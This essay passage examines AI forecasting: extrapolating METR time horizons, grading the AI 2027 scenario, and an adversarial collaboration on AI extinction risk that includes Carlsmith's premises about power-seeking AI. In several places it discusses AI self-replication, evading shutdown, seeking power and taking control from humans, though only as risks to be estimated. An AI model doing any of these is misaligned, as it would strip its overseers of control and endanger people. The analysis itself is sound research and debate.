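In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago, he and many sceptical colleagues used to say that the time to panic about AI would be when it broke out of containment or solved Millennium problems. He complains that when each of these things happens, people now say they had always expected it and name some further sign to wait for. Someone who said in advance that a sign would be strong evidence is committed to changing their mind when it appears. But an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be much stronger evidence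 about what AI can do than about whether it will do harm.

### Two sources of error

Todd traces his mistakes to two habits, one of which was expecting AI progress to return to its old trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether that would last. He often put his forecasts about halfway between the faster trend and the slower one, and the faster one continued.

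Suppose a quantity doubled every eight months for years, then began doubling every four months in the past year. Over the next two years, it will grow 8-fold on the old trend and 64-fold on the new one. A forecast halfway between them, at four and a half doublings, is about 23-fold. This is about a third of the actual growth if the new trend holds, and nearly three times the actual growth if the old trend returns.

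So the compromise was a sensible central guess for someone who couldn't tell which trend would continue, as long as the range around it covered both. Expecting a return to the average works when the recent burst was luck, but works badly when the burst has a cause that will persist. This burst may have had such a cause, since companies had begun to train models to reason at length before answering. "Follow the trend" also doesn't specify which trend to follow, as was the case with economic growth.

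His other mistake was reading benchmark scores on a linear scale. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who reads the first rise as a gain of two percentage points will expect a score of 10% to rise only to 12%.

Scores can't keep doubling once they pass 50%, so a better version uses the logarithm of the odds, as the statisticians did for Challenger's O-rings. During 2025 the top FrontierMath score went from 2% to about 40%, which multiplied the odds of solving a problem by about 33. Another nine months at that pace would give 90% by September 2026, close to the actual 94%. A straight line through the same two scores gives about 69%.

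However, that success is partly luck. If we start from o3's 24% instead of 2%, the same method gives only about 54% for September 2026. A better scale helps, but two data points are too few to give a reliable trend on any scale.

Psychologists had already found a related weakness. In experiments that Wagenaar and Sagaria published in 1975, people saw the start of an exponentially growing series and estimated a later value. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the correct figure, and explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help. However, they relied on intuition, and a forecaster can use a calculator.

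The revenue forecasts in AI Digest's survey show that knowing about exponential growth isn't enough to forecast it accurately. Many respondents wrote that they were assuming revenue would double or triple each year, but they were also starting from an outdated figure. Epoch AI estimates that the correct one was $6.4 billion. Tripling that gives $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion, which was 4.8 times the starting figure. Most of the remaining error came from the growth rate, which forecasters can't work out by choosing a linear or logarithmic scale.

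Extending trends has done well on at least one other question, about forecasting itself. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) notes that people who extend lines on graphs had long predicted that AI would overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. In 2025 Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote that language models still couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that AI agents have probably caught up with skilled humans on one leading test.

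### What forecasters got right

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on total output and employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, counts this forecast as a success. Assuming no change would have worked well for the growth rate of output over this period, though it was useless for benchmark scores. AI can improve on benchmarks without changing growth much if, as the economists' weak-links argument implies, output depends on many tasks that AI doesn't yet do.

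AI's practical use still grew faster than expected in some ways. Most of the panel thought 4% of work tasks would be AI-assisted by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Revenue exceeded almost every forecast. But AI Digest's readers expected public concern to grow about fivefold in 2025, and it barely changed. Forecasters could extrapolate from many past benchmark scores but had much less data on how people would react.

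Older surveys show a similar mixture. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. After ChatGPT appeared, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that, on the broadest summary, the researchers had got the pace "just right". By then AI could write school essays but could not fold laundry. Yet the blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that language models' progress in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. Both can be true, because language models turned out to matter far more than laundry folding, and errors in opposite directions cancel in an average over 32 milestones.

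The next large set of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, that will be weaker new evidence for the experts than the nine-to-one ratio suggests, because much of it will come from the same fast progress that produced the olympiad medal.

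## Extending measured AI trends beyond human level

A model can't score more than 100% on a test, so a trend in test scores is no guide to what happens after models solve nearly every problem. To look further ahead, forecasters often use the time horizon, which is the length of tasks that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR introduced this measure in 2025, and the LEAP panel forecast a version that uses an 80% success rate. The time horizon has no maximum, so anyone can extend the trend to tasks that take a person a month, a year or a lifetime. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". But its unit is human working time, so it is unclear what the trend means beyond human ability.

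### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, as the statisticians did for Challenger's O-rings, with task length in place of temperature. If p is the chance of success, t the length of the task and h the time horizon, the curve is:

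log(p / (1 − p)) = b × log(h / t)

When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50%. The number b controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1 and the horizon is 27 hours, the model has an 80% chance of completing a task of about 7 hours and a 20% chance of completing one of 108 hours.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. METR times people who are new to each task, so they resemble a freelancer more than an employee who knows the project. The 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and failed every time on another third.

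*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

The full title of their report adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In January METR (2026) had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and had estimated the rest. By May METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it needed new ones. Choices in the analysis also mattered more as models came close to solving all the tasks. In March METR (2026) found that correcting one statistical mistake lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

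The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by about as much as individuals differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

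Models are also weaker at work that a computer can't grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### From 27 hours to a working month

Going from 27 hours to a working month, about 167 hours, takes 2.63 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would get there about 9.5 months after METR's report, in September 2027. At the doubling time of about seven months in METR's original data, from 2019 to 2025, they would take about 18 months and get there in June 2028.

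The case for the faster pace, a doubling every 3.6 months (about 110 days), is that growth has kept speeding up. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

There is also a reason to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January 2026 update, attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward. Companies could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small share of their total spending, but not once it had become a large share. The post therefore predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027. Horizons were growing about tenfold a year when the post appeared, and a 3.6-month doubling time is about the same rate, so the slowdown had not arrived by November.

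It is better to keep both paces as separate possibilities than to average them. If the faster pace has a 70% chance, the average is 12 months, but neither pace leads to that date. The forecast should also include the uncertainty about today's horizon. If the true horizon is 2.3 times higher or lower than 27 hours, the faster pace gives a range of 5 to 14 months and the slower one 10 to 27. Together they give a range of 5 to 27 months, which is 22 months wide, compared with nine for the faster pace alone. People who need safeguards ready before AI can do a month's work should plan for the early end of the combined range, and people borrowing money based on the forecast should plan for the late end.

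Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a forecast of this kind in January 2026. The old trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and gave 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and by March she thought her forecast was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median. The new tasks are harder, so the comparison isn't exact, but she may have been too quick to give up a reasonable forecast because of one very imprecise measurement.

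### Where human timings run out

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people, so its method can't give a length to a task that no person has completed. For example, nobody knows how many hours a human mathematician would have needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so Alpöge's proof with Claude can't be plotted on the graph.

Practical problems arise much sooner. Timing two people on each of 50 month-long tasks would take 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of skilled work. Many people would also fail the tasks, and METR uses only the times from successful attempts. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%.

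People also become less reliable as tasks get longer, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task at which an AI is still more reliable than they are. This length doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's usual measure doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The post suggests that AI will reach human-level horizons around 2026 or 2027. METR has given these comparisons little weight because the people it timed had poor incentives to finish long tasks.

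On this measure, the horizon becomes infinite once the AI is more reliable than people at every length of task. An AI could get there by being slightly more reliable than a group of contractors, so an infinite horizon doesn't necessarily mean superintelligence.

Forecasting superintelligence from the trend in time horizons takes several further premises, and someone can accept the trend and still doubt any of them. Skill at checkable tasks has to carry over to judgement, such as choosing which research to pursue. Automated research has to speed up AI progress as a whole, instead of being held up by a lack of computing power or by slow experiments. That speedup also has to outpace the growing difficulty of finding improvements, which is the condition Ord gave for research by AI. Finally, models have to keep improving at things that no person can demonstrate or check.

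### How often technological trends break

Base rates can help in judging whether a trend will continue. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 historical trends and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which counts as a jump of 95 years.

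Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Twelve of the 38 (32%) had a jump of more than a century that clearly broke with the earlier pattern. Nuclear weapons caused one of the largest jumps. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful, and the first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful. The researchers found no jump of more than ten years in chess program ratings or image recognition.

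AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these shares are too high for technology in general. Even among these trends, clear century-sized jumps happened only about once per thousand years of each trend.

That rate is little help in forecasting time horizons, because jumps are measured in years of earlier progress, and a year is a large unit for a trend this fast. At the old pace, ten years of progress would multiply the horizon by more than 100,000. Going from 1 hour to 27 hours would have taken 33 months at that pace but took 20, so models are only about 13 months ahead of the old trend. AI Impacts would not count this as a jump, but a forecaster who missed the change of pace would soon be off by years.

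Trends in the historical data have also changed pace. After the invention of the printing press, the number of books began to double every 43 years instead of every 104. From 1987, the highest temperature at which a material was known to superconduct rose about 14 times as fast as before.

Trends can also break downwards, but the researchers counted only jumps ahead of the trend, so their figures can't be used to compare the two directions. Their cases do include long stalls, and *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020), describes two. Egyptian builders raised the record height of structures from about 13 metres to 146.5 in roughly a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. In the nineteenth century, the size of British warships followed a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Around that time Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the Great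 Eastern, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. Apparently nobody built a larger ship for 40 years.

### The curve in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is the best-known forecast of accelerating AI progress. In its scenario, AI takes over coding at a leading company in 2027, speeds up the research that produces its successors, and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. These estimates are consistent because AGI could arrive decades after 2027 but not decades before it.

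The forecast of coding ability assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the one before. One argument for this is that a person who can manage a six-month project needs few new skills to manage a year-long one. The table shows how much the assumption matters, counting in months from when the horizon is 27 hours. In the last column, the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The 10% is only illustrative.

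| Horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 18 | 9.5 | 9 |
| One working year | 44 | 22 | 17 |
| Ten working years | 67 | 34 | 23 |
| Infinite | Never | Never | 36 |

The accelerating curve reaches infinity on a definite date, as Roodman's did for world output. But for most of the next year it hardly differs from steady growth at the faster pace, so it will be some time before new measurements can distinguish them. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity. Growth has sped up since then, but a single change of pace would also explain that.

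### How the scenario's forecasts have done

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened. They estimated that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The average combines very different results. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

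Their grade for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph they originally published, which contained an error, and at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the model they had meant to use. The published curve seems the fairer standard, since it is the one readers saw.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's progress from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected somewhat later dates because they thought computing power and research staff would grow more slowly.

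Their own forecasts have moved in both directions:

| Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, with medians somewhat later |
| End of 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

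An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if this meant losing all its human software engineers. The standard for a superhuman AI researcher is higher, since the company would have to prefer AI alone to the world's best human researchers without AI.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April change. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months, but it is a judgement that measurements of time horizons cannot confirm.

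The November change came mainly from a study of one company. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of tests, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the tests' difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speedup.

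Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This matches METR's central figures, a total speedup of 1.9 times with 80% of the increase due to AI, which gives about 1.7. If the total speedup were 1.1 times, AI alone would be making progress only 1.08 times as fast. Outsiders can't check which total is closer to the truth, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

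Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the probability of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues kept the model, selected the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, and got a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. But when something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model may well be wrong, and selecting the futures that match doesn't correct it. They looked for the fault but reached no strong conclusions, so they are in a similar position to the designers of Castle Bravo.

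Simpler extrapolations, used alongside the model, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, later than the model's median. But these methods all extend the same recent burst of progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Objections to the extrapolation

In August 2026 the forecasters themselves listed what they called huge weaknesses in using time horizons (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They said it was unclear what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added that people strongly disagree about whether growth should accelerate, which can lead to vastly different forecasts. They have since preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

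In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) objects that test results are weak evidence of how AI performs on real work. He uses internal data from OpenAI and Google on the research tasks their staff give to AI. At 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those observed at Google. Time horizons from the original AI 2027 scenario were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

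A constant gap of that size would only delay the forecasts by about 18 months, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings at the current pace. Naam's finding that the gap was widening is more damaging to the forecasts. From June to October, OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations did. But four months is a short period, and Anthropic, whose speedup prompted the November forecasts, has not published comparable data. Naam considers the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead, and asks the company to release the figures that would settle the question.

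*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the more basic criticism that no scale of AI ability has equal steps. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as one from 20 to 30, but nobody can say whether going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks is the same improvement as going from ten hours to twenty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives some evidence for this. It analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

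This undermines part of the older trend more than the recent one, because the best models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025. Lewis's objection also has less force against a forecast that AI will do month-long software tasks by a certain date, because people can check that without deciding how big an improvement it is. The objection is a serious problem for claims that intelligence itself is growing exponentially, and equally for claims that it is levelling off.

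### Forecasting politics with a technical record

The forecasters behind AI 2027 have earned some trust on technical questions, and Todd's review also ranked the scenario among the most accurate. In December 2026 Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argued that this record does not carry over to politics and culture, which will increasingly determine how AI turns out. ("Alpha" is an investor's word for an edge over the market.)

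Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. He correctly expected chatbots that write notes to themselves while reasoning, followed by AI agents. He was also right that training runs would cost more than $100 million and that companies could pay for them out of revenue. But he also expected a large increase in AI propaganda, AI that shifted people's political views, and an internet divided into separate ideological systems. He now says he was mostly wrong about the propaganda and probably wrong about persuasion, and the division did not happen. In *AI 2027*, China brings its AI companies under central control by mid-2026, but in reality DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with each other.

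Nardo attributes forecasters' edge to taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously when the results sounded like science fiction. No such graph exists for how the public will respond to an accident, or whether the United States and China will negotiate. AI Digest's readers had the same trouble forecasting public concern about AI in 2025.

The examples come mostly from one person's forecasts, so we can't tell from them how large the difference is. Nardo also points out that AI 2027 is less precise than the 2021 essay, although a team spent months on it and was looking only two years ahead. That is weaker evidence, because the wider ranges may just mean that forecasters have become better at expressing their uncertainty.

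The difference matters for the November forecasts because they assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose someone puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 at 80% without a slowdown and 10% with one. Their overall probability is 59% if they think a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening, and 38% if they think it has a 60% chance. METR's measurements can help estimate the 80%, but estimating the chance of a slowdown requires political forecasting, and no one has shown much skill at that.

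## The risk that AI destroys humanity: sceptical and concerned forecasters compared

Even if we knew when superhuman AI would arrive, we would not know how likely it was to destroy humanity. Superforecasters and experts disagreed about that in the 2022 tournament and barely persuaded each other. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results. According to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025.

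### Eight weeks of argument

The institute recruited 22 people. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The other eleven were concerned about AI, and were either safety researchers or generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, helped to find the concerned group.

All participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated online and held video calls in pairs, where each had to summarise the other's view.

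The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. These small changes had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the gap, because each group could list most of the other's best arguments. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that when the sceptics listed the concerned group's arguments, they left out the first one on that group's own list, which was that human survival requires many things to go right.

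Adversarial collaborations seldom end in full agreement. In a survey reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scientists who had taken part in other such projects said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

### What would change their minds

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's forecast about something else. The participants looked for cruxes that would have answers by 2030 and would shift their estimates of catastrophe the most on average. A question about an event that would alarm everyone is a poor crux if nobody expects the event to happen. For example, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, but the median sceptic gave that only a 0.25% chance.

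From about 250 ideas, one question stood out as likely to bring the groups closer. It was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
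|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave such a finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which combine to about 22%. The expected gap is therefore 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the study's own measure, which uses logarithmic scores, answering the question closes 5.35% of the disagreement. Most of that comes from the case in which METR doesn't find these abilities and Yael worries less. If METR finds them, Blake and Yael end up further apart.

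Part of the reason is that a consistent forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%. So the sceptics could not have expected to change their minds much, however open-minded they were. This limit applies to any very low estimate, whether or not it is justified.

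The median sceptic would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if METR found the abilities, but that is still far below 20%. Doubts about what AI will be able to do therefore explain only part of the low estimate. Many sceptics also thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. Asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of people within five years, the median sceptic gave 1% and the median concerned participant 32%. The sceptics' estimate is ten times their figure for existential catastrophe, but most of the gap between the groups remains.

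Many popular topics were poor cruxes. Sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the concerned group gave it 10%. AI's proofs in 2026 look like the kind of event they had in mind, yet learning of such an event would have raised the median sceptic's estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that world economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. But ten participants thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, and eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, since it might mean that people had learned to control powerful AI.

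For each group, the most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would worry much less if three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants saw such a change as a sign of new evidence, which is sensible but leaves open what that evidence would be.

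### Agreement about the next thousand years

Although their headline forecasts differed, the groups agreed on other questions. The median sceptic put the chance of "powerful AI" by 2100 at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. Powerful AI meant AI that outperforms people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The groups also gave similar chances of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average wellbeing below 4 out of 10.

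| When severe harm occurs | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

The rows are separate medians, so they need not add up. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* presents this agreement as a sign that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe. That is fair, but the agreement depends on grouping extinction with much milder outcomes. The median forecast for AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 0.02% among the sceptics and 12% among the concerned forecasters.

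The groups also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. So the sceptics expected powerful AI this century but thought people would probably stay in charge for another 350 years.

The sceptics' reasons were that robots might lag behind software, AI might run short of useful training data, and a long tail of important tasks might still need people, as with self-driving cars. The median sceptic also gave about a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, against 4% for the concerned group.

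These reasons support a delay, but experience with robots and self-driving cars suggests one of decades, not centuries. A better explanation for the median of 2450 may be that many sceptics doubted AI would ever displace people, and three of the eleven answered "never". Suppose a forecaster gives "never" a 45% chance and, if displacement does happen, thinks it equally likely to come before or after 2100. The chance of displacement by 2100 is then 27.5%. It reaches 50% only at the date by which displacement is 91% likely to have happened, assuming it ever does, and that date could be centuries away. A median of 2450 therefore needn't mean that the sceptics expected a slow change.

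### Slow change and cleverer species

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would survive alongside machines more intelligent than themselves.

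The sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. This is partly supported by evidence that anyone can check: in many cases, new technologies have taken longer to spread than enthusiasts expected. This record is a good reason to expect delays between a new AI model and its use in factories or armies.

Humanity's long survival is weaker evidence. If we apply Sevilla and Erdil's formula to 300,000 years without extinction, the chance of extinction in the 77 years from 2023 is about 0.03%. But no machine was more capable than people during those 300,000 years, and the sceptics were 90% sure that such machines would exist by 2100. Since they expected conditions to change, they can't rely on the survival record to justify a low probability. For the years after powerful AI arrives, slow change is only an assumption unless something else supports it, such as a reason to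 expect that people will notice problems in time and respond well.

The concerned group started from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives. Large mammals died out on most continents after humans reached them. These extinctions are evidence too, but humans were the newcomer every time, so they amount to little more than one test of how a more intelligent species affects others. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often other species had died out.

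Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the comparison between AI and the rise of humans "suggestive, but far from airtight". His main reservation is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people will control much of how they build AI. He still takes the worry seriously, and in a later summary he describes AI developers as learning to build "something akin to a second advanced species". The comparison becomes a default assumption when someone expects extinction until others prove that AI is safe, without explaining why AI would compete with people as humans competed with mammoths.

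One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the concerned group relies on long theoretical arguments because it has the burden of proof. People who predict a break with history have to explain it, while their opponents can point to the record. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that an argument's failure to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is a strong sign that it is weak. The sign would be stronger if accurate short-run forecasters were known to judge long-run risks better, but the results of the 2022 tournament showed no clear link.

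### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith set out one such argument in enough detail for people to put numbers on it. It concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they understand what they could gain from having power over people. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

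| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
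| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith hesitated most over the third and fifth premises. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many dangerous systems before anyone deployed them. He also saw a very big difference between $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the loss of all human control.

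He warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and low and high values for the premises gave estimates from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10%. As of late 2026, the first two premises look much more likely to be true than they did in 2021. Setting both to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives an estimate of 9.9%.

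In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that Carlsmith's estimate of 5% was "much too low". He also disagreed with how Carlsmith modelled the risk. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that in Carlsmith's model a catastrophe requires all six conditions, while in Soares's any one of several conditions is enough.

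### Steps to disaster and conditions for safety

One concerned participant in the 2023 project, who used the alias Teshi, thought this difference divided the two groups. Sceptics listed the things that had to happen for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities, which Teshi called "default-success" reasoning. Concerned participants listed the things that had to happen for humanity to survive, which Teshi called "default-failure".

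A forecaster's answer can depend on whether they list the steps that disaster requires or the conditions that safety requires, even if they are equally confident about every item on either list. If disaster requires six independent steps, each with an 80% chance, the chance of disaster is 0.8^6, or 26%. If safety requires six independent conditions, each with an 80% chance, the chance of safety is 26% and the chance of disaster is 74%.

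Different wording alone can't produce this gap. The opposite of "all six steps happen" is "at least one step fails", so six steps at 80% are the same as six barriers that each have a 20% chance of holding, any one of which would be enough to save us. Carlsmith rewrote his own argument in this form, beginning with a 35% chance that nobody can build the systems by 2070, and still got a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. The 74% comes from a different claim about the world, that the failure of any single barrier is fatal.

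Forecasters who list the steps to disaster count humanity as safe if any step fails, even though AI could cause a catastrophe by another route. Listing the conditions for safety has the opposite problem, because humanity then counts as doomed if any condition fails, even though people could recover. To justify either list, a forecaster needs evidence about what happens when one item fails. Carlsmith accepts that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises are false, and would add a percentage point or two for that. The concerned group needs to make a similar allowance for mistakes that people notice and correct.

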